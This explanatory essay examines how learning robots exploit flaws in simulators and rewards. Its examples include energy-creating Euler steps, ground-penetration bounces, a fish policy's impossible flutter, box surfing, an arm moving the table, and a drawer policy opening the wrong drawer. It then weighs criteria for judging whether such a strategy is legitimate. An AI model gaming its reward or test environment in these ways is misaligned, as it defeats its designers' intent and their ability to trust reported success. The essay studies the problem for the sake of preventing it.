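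where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of vibrations per second. Suppose the spring starts out stretched and the mass starts at rest. In the first step the mass picks up speed, but its old speed was zero, so the program leaves it where it was. The mass now has energy of motion, and the spring has lost none of its own.

The total energy is $E = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2$. Putting the new position and speed into this formula, the terms that contain both $x$ and $v$ cancel, which leaves

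$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + h^2\omega^2\right)E_n$$

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step, and the gain rises steeply with frequency. The table shows the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy.

| Vibrations per second | Steps of 1 millisecond | Steps of 0.1 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
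| 5 | 2.7 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 51 | 1.48 |

An engineer who tested this simulator on slow movements would find a 4 per cent error and might accept it. Small parts can also make the fastest movements most easily, because a part with a hundredth of the mass vibrates ten times as fast on the same spring.

Karl Sims encountered simulator exploitation when he evolved virtual creatures to swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some creatures learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and sent them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Torques rather than springs moved their joints, so the table cannot be used to predict how much energy they gained. Sims (1994) warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit bugs in a simulation.

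A small change to the method removes most of the error. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, part of the documentation for a current robot simulator, describes updating the speed first and then using the new speed to update the position. With this order, the energy of the spring at 10 vibrations per second wobbles by about 3 per cent either way but does not keep growing. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, a manual for another simulator, rates this version as better at conserving energy but lists both versions as unstable for stiff systems. A spring's energy grows without bound once $h\omega$ exceeds 2, which with steps of 1 millisecond means about 318 vibrations per second. A 10-gram part pressed against a contact spring of 40,000 newtons per metre would reach that limit.

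### Overlapping bodies

Collisions are another source of free energy. A simulator checks for contact only once per step, so a fast body can be clear of the ground at one step and inside it at the next. The simulator then has to push the body out. If it treats the ground as a stiff spring, the force depends on how deep the body is, even though the body did no work against the spring to get there.

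In a made-up example, a foot weighs 100 grams and moves down at 1 metre per second in a simulator with 10-millisecond steps. In the worst case, the foot is just above the ground at one step and 10 millimetres below it at the next. If the ground pushes back with 10 newtons per millimetre, it pushes the foot with 100 newtons for a whole step. That changes the foot's speed by 10 metres per second, so it leaves the ground at 9 metres per second, nine times its arrival speed. With 1-millisecond steps, the foot would sink at most 1 millimetre before the first push and would leave at about the speed it arrived.

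Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it estimated would be more stable. Evolution exploited this by reducing the robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The team stopped this by raising the minimum body size, adding damping at the ground and changing how the simulator chose the time step.

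Other collision exploits relied on plain bugs. Some of Sims's creatures struck the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error that threw the creatures into the air. During development of the video game NERO, simulated robots learned a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls.

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that newer simulators have largely replaced contact springs with rigid contact, in which the program solves for forces that keep bodies apart and respect friction limits. Overlaps can still occur. *Midas* (2022) compares Bullet, a widely used physics engine, with a simulator designed to rule out overlaps. In each, a policy learned to put an object into a close-fitting container. After 30 rounds of training, many of the successes in Bullet had the object partly inside the container's wall, and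 most of the final positions in Bullet lay outside the region that a solid object could reach. In the other simulator, no test produced an overlap, and the policy succeeded more often after the same amount of training, so the task was not too hard to do properly. Overlaps can also cause false failures, when the simulator ejects a part that the robot had placed correctly.

### Commands that no motor could follow

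*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) attributes legged robots' failed transfers from simulation to hardware mainly to motors and communication delays. Because simulated motors usually respond at once, a policy can earn reward with commands that a real motor would follow late, weakly or not at all.

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, met this problem with a soft robotic fish at ETH Zurich. A single motor bends the fish's tail by pulling on two tendons. Simulating the swirling water behind the tail would take too long for millions of practice steps, so the team used a much cruder model, in which the force of the water depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant. For a stroke of size $A$ and frequency $f$,

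$$v = 2\pi f A, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

A stroke of 30 degrees once a second has the same peak speed as a stroke of 3 degrees ten times a second, so the simulator gives both the same thrust. A real fish makes large strokes and gets much of its thrust from the swirls they leave behind, but the simulator doesn't model those swirls. When the policy could command the motor's angle directly, it learned the small, fast stroke.

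The flutter took little torque in simulation because the simulated motor had too little rotor inertia. The team measured the real motor only after its pool tests, and found about eleven times the rotor inertia it had assumed, a delay of about 14 milliseconds where it had assumed none, and a top speed of around 5 radians per second. With the measured inertia, the 3-degree flutter would need about 2.3 newton metres just to turn the rotor back and forth, which is all the torque the motor has. With the assumed inertia, it would need about 0.2 newton metres.

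A ceiling on stroke frequency worked, but two obvious repairs did not. Under a cap on motor speed, the policy could still reach the permitted speed with smaller, more frequent strokes. A filter that smoothed the commands shrank fast strokes, and the policy raised the frequency further to compensate. To impose the ceiling, the policy was made to set the size, frequency and centre of a rhythmic stroke, and a separate program turned these settings into motor commands that stayed within the limit. Maloney and colleagues had measured how water acts on the tail between 1 and 4 strokes per second, so they set the ceiling at 4 in training.

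They then calculated the share of the tail's motion that stayed below 4 cycles per second, weighting the motion by its speed squared because that produces thrust in the model. The share was 97 per cent with the ceiling and 44 per cent with direct control. With the filter, it was 93 per cent while the fish swam forward, but only 68 per cent in episodes where the fish reversed.

The policy with the ceiling controlled the real fish in an outdoor pool without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 ordinary trials and in 5 of 8 trials where somebody disturbed the fish or the water. The team placed the targets by hand, so these counts are not a general success rate, but they show that a policy trained in a very crude simulator can work.

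Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to fail, but they write that "we never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish". They had no measurements of the water at the flutter's frequencies, so they could not say whether the predicted thrust was right. The policies they compared had also trained with different models of the water and the motor. The flutter is probably an exploit, given what it would demand of the motor, but nobody has tested it.

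*Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics* reports a similar comparison on real hardware, using small drones that had to fly in a triangle. One evolved controller gave low-level commands, and the other gave higher-level commands that conventional control software carried out. Both worked in simulation, but only the higher-level one worked on the real drones. This supports the idea behind the fish's stroke generator, although two controllers are a small sample.

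### Learned simulators

A learned simulator uses a neural network instead of a physics engine's equations to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. A policy can train on sequences of these predictions, called imagined episodes, as it would in ordinary simulation. The network's only information about physics comes from its training recordings.

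Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model, a published system that simulates a four-legged robot, ANYmal D. Its developers had released their code, one trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking in which the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the network, checked that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new copies on the recording. He then trained policies inside three of these copies and tested the policies in a physics model of the robot that he had built in MuJoCo.

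Inside the learned simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained in the developers' released network fell in only 10 per cent of its episodes but had a lower imagined score than these policies, so the imagined scores could not be used to predict the falls.

Much of this happened because the recording contained no falls. A separate part of the network predicts when a fall ends an episode, and it had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases. Policy training then moved the robot into unfamiliar states. By Singh's measure, the imagined movements of the failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' own walking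 policy.

More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little further on data from his physics model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Accuracy tests use recorded movements, so they can miss errors in the unrecorded movements that a policy tries during training. Running the developers' trusted policy inside each copy and measuring how well it followed commands was a better guide to which copies would produce working policies, although this may only have measured how far a copy had moved from the original network.

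Singh, an independent researcher, worked alone, mostly on a 2017 laptop, and used no real robot. He trained his rebuilt networks on 0.13 per cent as much data as the original developers reported using, and those developers reported transferring policies to hardware with a later version of their system. The audit is good evidence that a learned simulator without examples of failure can fail to show a policy when it has failed. It provides little evidence about how often this happens in well-funded laboratories.

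### Repairing the simulator

The natural response to an exploit is to fix the fault behind it, and this can work well. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues regard such exploits as a useful way to find bugs.

But each repair removes only the fault that somebody has found. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The next search's result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

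### Noise and randomised physics

Another approach leaves the simulator's faults in place but adds random noise so that controllers can't rely on them. In the mid-1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise to add. They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, to avoid obstacles or to approach a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times at each of three noise levels: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

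| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores were the researchers' own judgements, but individual cases show why the wrong amount of noise was harmful. Without noise, one controller turned exactly 90 degrees every time and circled the simulated room forever. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit obstacles on the side where the controller ignored its sensors.

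In a simulation with double the real noise, one controller came to depend on the noise. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings from both light sensors were slightly too low to drive it forward. Random fluctuations in the simulation occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot advanced. On the real robot the fluctuations were smaller, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* advises that too much noise is better than too little if developers cannot match the real level. The Khepera scores support this only weakly, since double noise did slightly better than no noise on one task and slightly worse on the other.

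Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that noise must change between trials. Noise that is always present at the same level is another dependable feature of the simulated world. He proposed that designers choose the few real effects a task requires, model those roughly, and vary them a little between trials. Everything else in the simulator should vary so much between trials that no controller can use it and still score well every time.

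Jakobi tried this method on a Khepera robot that had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. His simulator used an endless corridor instead of one ending in a junction. Sensors with a range of 8 centimetres can't tell the two apart until the robot nears the junction, and there the simulator varied the readings at random between trials. The program had only about 300 lines of code, but controllers that reliably scored well in it also worked robustly on the real robot. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to walking in a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors.

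Robot developers now call a similar practice domain randomisation. If $\xi$ stands for one random choice of friction, mass and other settings, training looks for the policy with the best average score over all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

If an exploit scores 100 in the versions of the simulator where it works and 0 in the rest, it averages 10 when it works in one version out of ten. This is well below the average of an ordinary gait that scores 60 in every version. An exploit that works in eight versions out of ten averages 80, which is higher than the gait's average.

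Randomising a simulator's parameters does not correct an error that all the versions share. Changing the mass or friction of a simulated swimmer does not stop Euler's method from adding energy. Maloney and colleagues varied their fluid coefficients by up to 20 per cent, but thrust still depended only on the tail's speed, so a flutter remained as good as a full stroke. Jakobi thought the hardest part of his method was spotting which features of a simulator have no basis in reality, since they are often subtle side effects of the programming. He also warned that too much variation may prevent any successful controller from evolving.

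Developers often combine randomisation with more accurate models of the parts that matter most. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes training a policy for an earlier ANYmal on 30 simulated versions of the robot with randomly varied mass properties. Instead of assuming perfect motors, as is usual, the simulation used a neural network to predict the torque each motor would produce. This makes it harder for the policy to earn reward with commands that a real motor couldn't carry out, provided the network is accurate for the commands the policy tries.

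### Limits and penalties

A limit on commands can block an exploit completely, as the frequency ceiling did for the fish. But the designer has to know what to limit. A policy can easily get around a limit on the wrong quantity, as the speed cap shows. The motor limits in *AlphaNIST* likewise don't constrain the simulated contacts.

A limit can also remove useful movements. The fish reached none of its four targets between 90 and 120 degrees to the side, because its stroke generator could not make a tight enough turn in that pool. And a limit protects the robot only if the real system uses the same one. The team mistakenly set the limit to 6 strokes per second on the real fish, so every stroke was 1.5 times as fast as it should have been. Partly because of this mistake, only 62 per cent of the real fish's motion was below 4 cycles per second.

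Some designers use the reward to discourage exploits. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) penalizes a humanoid robot for abrupt changes in its commands, because the real robot cannot move that quickly, and adds two further penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics". A penalty is easier to add than a new physics engine, but an exploit that earns more reward than the penalty subtracts will still raise the score.

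With a learned simulator, designers can set a price on being in unfamiliar territory. The second version of the Robotic World Model makes five predictions of each next state and subtracts their disagreement from the reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The five predictions should agree where the network has seen plenty of data and differ where it has not.

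Singh found that disagreement among the released network's five predictions was a good guide to which predictions were worse. Its rank correlation with the error after 100 steps was 0.90. But the disagreement greatly understated the size of the error. Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps for it to cover 68 per cent of outcomes, as a calibrated estimate would. A larger $\lambda$ could make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows during the episode. One cause of the underestimate is that the five predictions share 89 per cent of their parameters, so they tend to have the same errors. Even five separate networks could all predict that a robot will stay upright if their training data contained no falls.

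A penalty that is too strong can stop a policy from learning the task. Suppose each step of walking adds 1 point and the penalty subtracts 1.2. A policy that walks for 228 steps loses 45.6 points, while one that ends the episode after a single step loses 0.2. Something similar happened when Singh trained a network on 6 million steps of simulated motion. During training, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh traced part of the problem to his own design, which scaled the data badly and gave the network too little training, so the result suggests setting the penalty carefully but doesn't show that the method fails in general.

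### When realism gets in the way

All of these measures limit what a policy can do or benefit from in training. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers now take this too far, and that strict realism can keep a robot from finding good behaviour. They point out that heavy randomisation makes policies overly cautious, so many teams rely on one carefully measured simulator instead. Matching that simulator to the robot takes so much work that teams then find it hard to switch to another that might be better for learning.

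Their main example is the large humanoid. At the start of training, a policy sends random target angles to the joints. A light robot responds by stuttering, the stuttering turns into quick little steps, and the robot soon learns to stand and walk. In a heavy robot this breaks down. The controller at each joint applies a torque equal to the distance from the target angle times a gain, $K_p$, and a heavier robot needs a higher gain to hold itself up. If every dimension grows by a factor $c$, then

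$$K_p \propto c^4, \qquad \tau_{\max} \propto c^3, \qquad \frac{\tau_{\max}}{K_p} \propto \frac{1}{c}$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the most torque the motor can produce. The last ratio is the distance from the target at which the motor reaches its limit. If a small robot's motor reaches it at 0.4 radians, the motor of a robot twice the size reaches it at 0.2. Random targets then push the motors to their limits so often that the robot learns very slowly. Lower gains would make learning easier, but the policy would transfer badly to the real machine.

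Morgenstein and colleagues propose using two simulators in turn. The first is deliberately idealised, with low gains, no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque or speed. While a policy learns to walk there, a second network learns to predict the robot's next posture and movement. A new policy then trains in a simulator that engineers have checked against the real robot, and is rewarded for reproducing the predicted motion with realistic motors. The team used this method to train Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, where several team members work, and ran the resulting policy on the real robot without further training.

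The second stage should remove many exploits from the first. A motion that depends on impossible torque will be hard to reproduce once the motors have limits, so a policy that attempts it will lose reward. The paper gives no success rates, though, and does not compare Apollo's policy with one trained in the realistic simulator from the start. The scaling argument is a plausible reason to expect big robots to learn slowly, but a single working robot does not show how much the extra stage helped.

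The method also depends on the checked simulator modelling the motion in question correctly. A policy for the robotic fish could learn its flutter in the idealised stage, but a realistic motor model in the second stage would probably rule it out. If the flutter were slow enough for the motor to follow, however, only a better model of the water could distinguish it from a proper stroke.

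## Criteria for a legitimate strategy

A developer who has repaired the simulator and limited the motors may still find a robot doing something odd, and has to decide whether to accept it. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego brick at the undesirable end and AlphaGo's "move 37" at the desirable end, but write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal.

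On their spectrum, a solution's position depends on how correctly the designers specified the task. This is easy to judge in Go because the rules define winning completely and AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so any legal move that helped it win was a good one. Robot tasks have no rules that completely define success. Judging whether the Lego reward was correct requires knowing what its designers wanted, which is often what people disagree about.

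Whether a strategy is legitimate also depends on the purpose of the training. Researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know how well each algorithm pursues its objective. Krakovna and colleagues argue that for these researchers, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign. For someone who wants a robot arm to stack bricks, exploiting a loophole is a failure. They could all agree on how the arm moved and what it scored but still disagree about whether its strategy was legitimate, so measuring the robot alone can't settle the question. Once they agree on a purpose, they can often easily check whether the robot served it.

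Six criteria offer more guidance than a spectrum from skill to exploitation alone. Each has a reasonable argument for it but gives a wrong or doubtful answer in at least one real case.

### The designer expected it

A designer who foresees a strategy has had a chance to reject it. If an arm grasps a peg as expected, somebody has probably considered how grasping affects the peg, the gripper and the table, but nobody has considered the effects of a strategy that no one expected.

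OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a useful test. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes two teams of simulated agents in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders score a point while all of them are out of sight and lose a point while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' scores are the reverse. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but the reward has no term for objects.

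The agents went through six stages, starting with running and chasing. The hiders then built shelters from boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders put the ramps out of reach. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the team calls box surfing. In the last stage, the hiders locked every box before the seekers could use one.

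According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers had predicted chasing and forts but not box surfing. The team writes in *Emergent tool use* that it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies. If a strategy is legitimate only when the researchers expected it, the forts were legitimate and box surfing was not.

That verdict on surfing may be right, but the reason for it is poor. Applied strictly, the criterion rules out any surprising competence. Using a ramp to get over a wall is as sensible as building a fort, but it would be illegitimate if nobody had predicted it. So would move 37 and the spinning robots that reached the light more reliably than the textbook design. The criterion would also excuse any exploit that somebody had predicted, including the use of simulator bugs, which Karl Sims warned that evolving creatures would find.

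### It satisfies the written specification

In games, any move the rules allow is legitimate, so a chess player who wins with an ugly but legal move has not cheated. Applying the same criterion to robots seems fair because designers choose the rewards and should take responsibility for whatever they leave out. A program can also check this criterion without anyone having to explain what they meant. It is probably the right criterion for testing a learning algorithm.

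Requiring a robot's strategy to meet its specification excludes almost nothing if the specification is the reward, because every successful exploit satisfies the reward as written. The problem is older than machine learning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) mentions a captive dolphin in Mississippi that learned it would get fish for bringing trash to its handler. It hid the trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to hand over, which earned it more fish.

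A designer could treat the plain-language description of a task as part of the specification, along with the code. In 2018, a user of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated training tasks, reported a case in which an arm satisfied the code but not the description. The arm had to push a block to a target position on a table, and it learned to move the table instead. The program measured the distance from the block to a fixed point in the simulated room, so the arm could succeed by moving the table until the block reached that point, while hardly pushing the block itself.

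A longer task description helps only up to a point. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests language-model agents in text games, points out that a description specifies what an agent should do but doesn't list every action it may or may not take. Some actions are therefore neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. Few people writing a pushing task, for example, would think to add that the table must stay where it is.

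It can even be unclear which part of the specification is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which designers generally fix by changing what they reward, from environments with too few constraints, which they generally fix by repairing bugs or adding constraints. But the reward and the environment specify the task together, so the boundary between the two faults is "necessarily fuzzy". The moved table could count as either fault. A designer could stop the arm from gaining anything by moving the table if they bolted the simulated table to the floor or measured the block's position relative to the table.

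### The designer would endorse it once informed

If designers can judge a strategy after seeing it, they can accept good surprises as well as reject bad ones. Cully's team had not imagined a robot that walks on its elbows, but they could still approve of one.

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind supplied useful vocabulary for this in 2018, when they distinguished ideal, design and revealed specifications. Rudner and Toner explain the terms with a robot that moves a mug:

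- The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants. The robot should move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else.
- The design specification is what the designer actually builds into the system. It might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place.
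- The revealed specification is what the robot is seen to do in the real world.

In these terms, a strategy is legitimate if the revealed specification matches the ideal one, whether or not it matches the design.

The mug example shows how easily the design can differ from the ideal. The formula, as Rudner and Toner describe it, has no term for breaking the mug, so a robot could slam the mug down in the right place, well away from everything else, and lose no points for cracking it. The formula can also be too strict. A robot might lose points for passing close to a bowl without touching it, even if this bothers nobody. In *AI and safety*, Alexander (2018) reminded a mailing list for safety engineers that such gaps also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software.

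The ideal specification is hypothetical, so the practical substitute is to show designers what the robot did and ask whether they approve. Their answer depends on what they see. People who watched the hovering hand from one camera angle approved of it, and Marc Schoenauer's team was delighted with its underground rock layouts until a seismic expert saw them. Designers may need to see the contact forces, the failed attempts and a list of side effects, and sometimes to consult a specialist. Their interests can also influence their answer. A team that has to ship a product next month may be inclined to approve whatever the robot does.

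It is also unclear whose intent should count. Rudner and Toner define the ideal specification by what the designer wants, but they describe specification gaming as a departure from what the operator wanted. The designer and operator are often the same person in a laboratory, but not in a home. An engineer might approve of a cleaning robot that drags chairs aside to reach the corners, while an owner with a soft wooden floor might object. It seems reasonable to let the people who must live with the damage veto a strategy, but a developer cannot consult all of them before training.

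*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* counts box surfing as one of the six stages of emergent strategy that are its main result, but its discussion also includes surfing among "unwanted behaviors" that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. These classifications are compatible because surfing was good evidence that competition can keep producing new strategies, but also a fault for anyone who wanted a realistic arena.

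Intent is hardest to establish for cases that nobody considered. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, treats the user's intent as existing before the instruction and being partly lost when the user writes it down. The lost part includes requirements the user never stated, constraints the user assumed, and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. This fits some robot tasks well. For example, an engineer who saw connectors crack when a robot dropped them might decide that robots should never drop connectors, but forget to tell the next robot's designers. If that robot drops a connector, it still violates a real intention.

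The designers of the pushing task may never have pictured a moving table, and so may never have decided whether to allow one. They would probably have said no if asked, so it is natural to say that their intent excluded it. The pushing strategy in *SimpleVLA-RL* is harder to judge. When the instruction is to "place" an object, a designer might accept a push if asked about the object's final position, but refuse it if asked what "place" means. In that case, the designer is making a new decision rather than reporting an existing intention, and would do well to write it down.

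Rudner and Toner describe inverse reward design, a training method that allows for this uncertainty. The system treats its reward as one piece of evidence about what is good rather than a full definition of it, which makes it more cautious in unfamiliar situations and more likely to seek correction. A robot trained this way might not move the table, but it also might not try walking on its elbows.

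### It relies on effects that exist where the robot will work

A legitimate strategy must work in the physical world, regardless of what anyone wants the robot to do. Sims's twitching swimmers fail this criterion because they could not get free energy from real water. When hardware is available, developers can often test a strategy by running it on the robot.

The phrase "where the robot will work" is difficult to apply, as a famous experiment without a simulator shows. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock or external timing parts. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than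 the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits set the connections and functions of the cells. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A program loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the output voltage. It then bred the next 50 strings mainly from the better performers. None of the first circuits could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best one gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other, and switched between them without visible delay. The experiment took two to three weeks.

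Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and checking whether performance got worse. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also relied on how transistors behave when connected in ways a digital designer would avoid, rather than using logic gates for their usual purpose of switching fully on or off.

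These effects were all real, and the circuit worked perfectly on that chip in that laboratory, so it meets the criterion there, but not for an engineer who needs the design to work on other chips or at other temperatures. Thompson wanted evolution to use the chip's physics freely, which is probably why the circuit needed so few cells. Digital designers give up this freedom so that one design will work on every chip.

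A developer has to specify which machines a strategy must work on, and under what conditions, before asking whether its effects are real. This applies even to training on real hardware, because a policy tuned on one arm could come to depend on a loose joint that no other arm has.

Box surfing raises a different difficulty, because whether it uses real effects depends on what sort of body the simulated agent represents. In the hide-and-seek simulator, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it is not touching the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the force moves them both. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because the person has to push backward on the crate to move forward, and the two forces cancel unless the floor supplies some friction. A drone gripping a crate could do it, because its propellers push against the air. The agents in this game do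 not represent any particular machine. If they will only ever act in the game, all their tactics meet the criterion, just as move 37 does.

If a robot has to leave the simulator, its strategy must rely on real physical effects, but a strategy that does so can still be bad. The policies that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's scores also opened the wrong drawer more often on a real arm, where the friction, the handle and the pull were not simulated. An arm that moves a light table may be relying on real physics too.

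### It would still pay if the flaw were repaired

An exploit gets its advantage from a flaw, so removing the flaw should remove the advantage. Once the Lego reward is corrected, flipping earns nothing and stacking earns as much as before. The same test works for flaws in simulated physics. A swimmer that moves by pushing water backward should still make progress after the simulator is fixed so that it no longer creates energy, although it may be slower.

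Thompson had to make a repair of this kind before his circuit could evolve. He scored each circuit by how differently it responded to the two tones:

$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Here $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over test tone $t$, $S_1$ is the set of five low tones, and $S_{10}$ is the set of five high ones. With $k_1$ and $k_2$ equal, a circuit that copied its input to its output scored above zero, because the measurement gave slightly different readings for the two tones. Evolution could not progress beyond these useless circuits. Thompson then measured this bias and set the two constants about 0.7 per cent apart, so that copying no longer scored above zero. The circuit that evolved afterward did not depend on the bias.

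To test whether a strategy depends on a simulator flaw, a developer can fix the flaw and then either rerun the same policy or train a new one. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a walking robot learned on a simulated floor that was too slippery. With the friction corrected, the old policy may fall over because its timing is wrong, yet a new training run may arrive at almost the same gait, which would show that the gait itself did not depend on the flaw. Retraining takes more compute, but it is the better test of a strategy.

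*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists questions that help a developer find the flaw. If the reward rises but task performance does not, the developer should look for a loophole in the reward. If a policy does something that looks physically impossible, the developer should test whether a scripted policy, which follows fixed commands and learns nothing, can reproduce it. If the script works, the developer has isolated the effect and can rerun the script after the repair. The first check requires someone to choose a measure of task performance and the team to record it separately from the reward.

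The repair test also assumes that people agree on what counts as a flaw. In hide-and-seek, an obvious candidate is the rule that lets agents push themselves along while off the ground. Without it, box surfing would no longer earn reward. But hiders can also lock a box without bolts or tools so that seekers can't move it, which is no more realistic. If the designers removed locking, shelters might stop earning reward too, since seekers could pull them apart. Yet nobody calls the shelters an exploit, because OpenAI added locking on purpose and didn't foresee surfing. In this case, the repair test depends on the designers' intent after all.

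People with different aims can also disagree about the same effect. A digital designer would see signals that leak between unconnected cells as a defect, but Thompson saw them as part of the material he was working with.

The test's result can also depend on the size of the correction. If the moved table weighs 5 kilograms in the simulator and the designer changes that to 10, pushing it may still be worthwhile. At 100 kilograms it probably will not be. The sensible choice is the weight of the table the robot will face, but for a benchmark with no real counterpart, there is no such weight to use. Passing the test also shows only that a strategy does not depend on the flaw that was corrected. A gait that still works after friction is corrected may depend on a simulated motor that responds too fast.

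### It respects limits that nobody wrote down

A strategy can use real physics and reach the goal but still violate an unstated limit on damage, safety or cost. Someone who asks a person to fetch a mug, for example, does not have to add that it should arrive unbroken. These limits are part of the ideal specification even when no term in the reward represents them.

In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues count an attempt as a wrong-object failure only if the requested task fails, so an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. They therefore also measured the share of simulated attempts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further open, whether or not the requested task succeeded. Robometer training raised this share by 15.7 percentage points. Wrong-object failures account for 10.9 of those points, so the other 4.8 must be successes in which the arm also opened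 the upper drawer. These make up nearly half of the 10.2-point rise in successes.

Training on the measured opening of the middle drawer did not prevent this entirely. By the same calculation, 3.4 of the 13.9 points it added to the success rate came from attempts in which the upper drawer was open too. The reward measured the middle drawer accurately but did not penalize opening another one.

Whether it matters that the second drawer moved depends on the owner and on what is in the drawer. The 20-millimetre limit is also a choice. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer training increased wrong-object failures at every limit they tried from 5 to 40 millimetres, so their conclusion about the reward holds across that range. However, whether a single attempt that moved the drawer by 15 millimetres counts as a failure depends on the limit.

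A harder problem is that the list of unwritten limits is endless. Every strategy uses energy, takes time and wears out some part of the robot, so these effects can't all be prohibited. Limits can also conflict. Moving an arm more slowly makes it less likely to break a mug, but may make the delivery late. People have to decide how much damage to each object is acceptable, and they often do so only after a robot has caused some.

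In OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment, some hiders learned to take a box and run away with it indefinitely when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The limit is obvious to anyone who has played the game, but nothing in the reward discouraged agents from breaking it until OpenAI added a penalty for going too far outside. Once a limit is in the reward, a program can check whether agents obey it, but a policy can also learn ways around it, as the robotic fish did when researchers capped its motor speed.

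### Two questions

People's expectations are a poor guide to whether a strategy is legitimate, and whether it matches the written reward matters mainly to people who are testing algorithms. The other criteria amount to two questions, whether the strategy's effects are real and whether anybody wants its outcome. Effects are real if they occur under the conditions where the robot has to work. The outcome is wanted when informed people would accept it, along with its side effects, if it happened in reality as it does in training. Repairing a suspected flaw is a way to investigate either question.

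| | Outcome wanted | Depends on who is asked | Outcome not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effects real** | Move 37; robots that spin towards a light; pushing a table leg against the table for a better grip | Opening both drawers | Flipped brick; opening only the wrong drawer |
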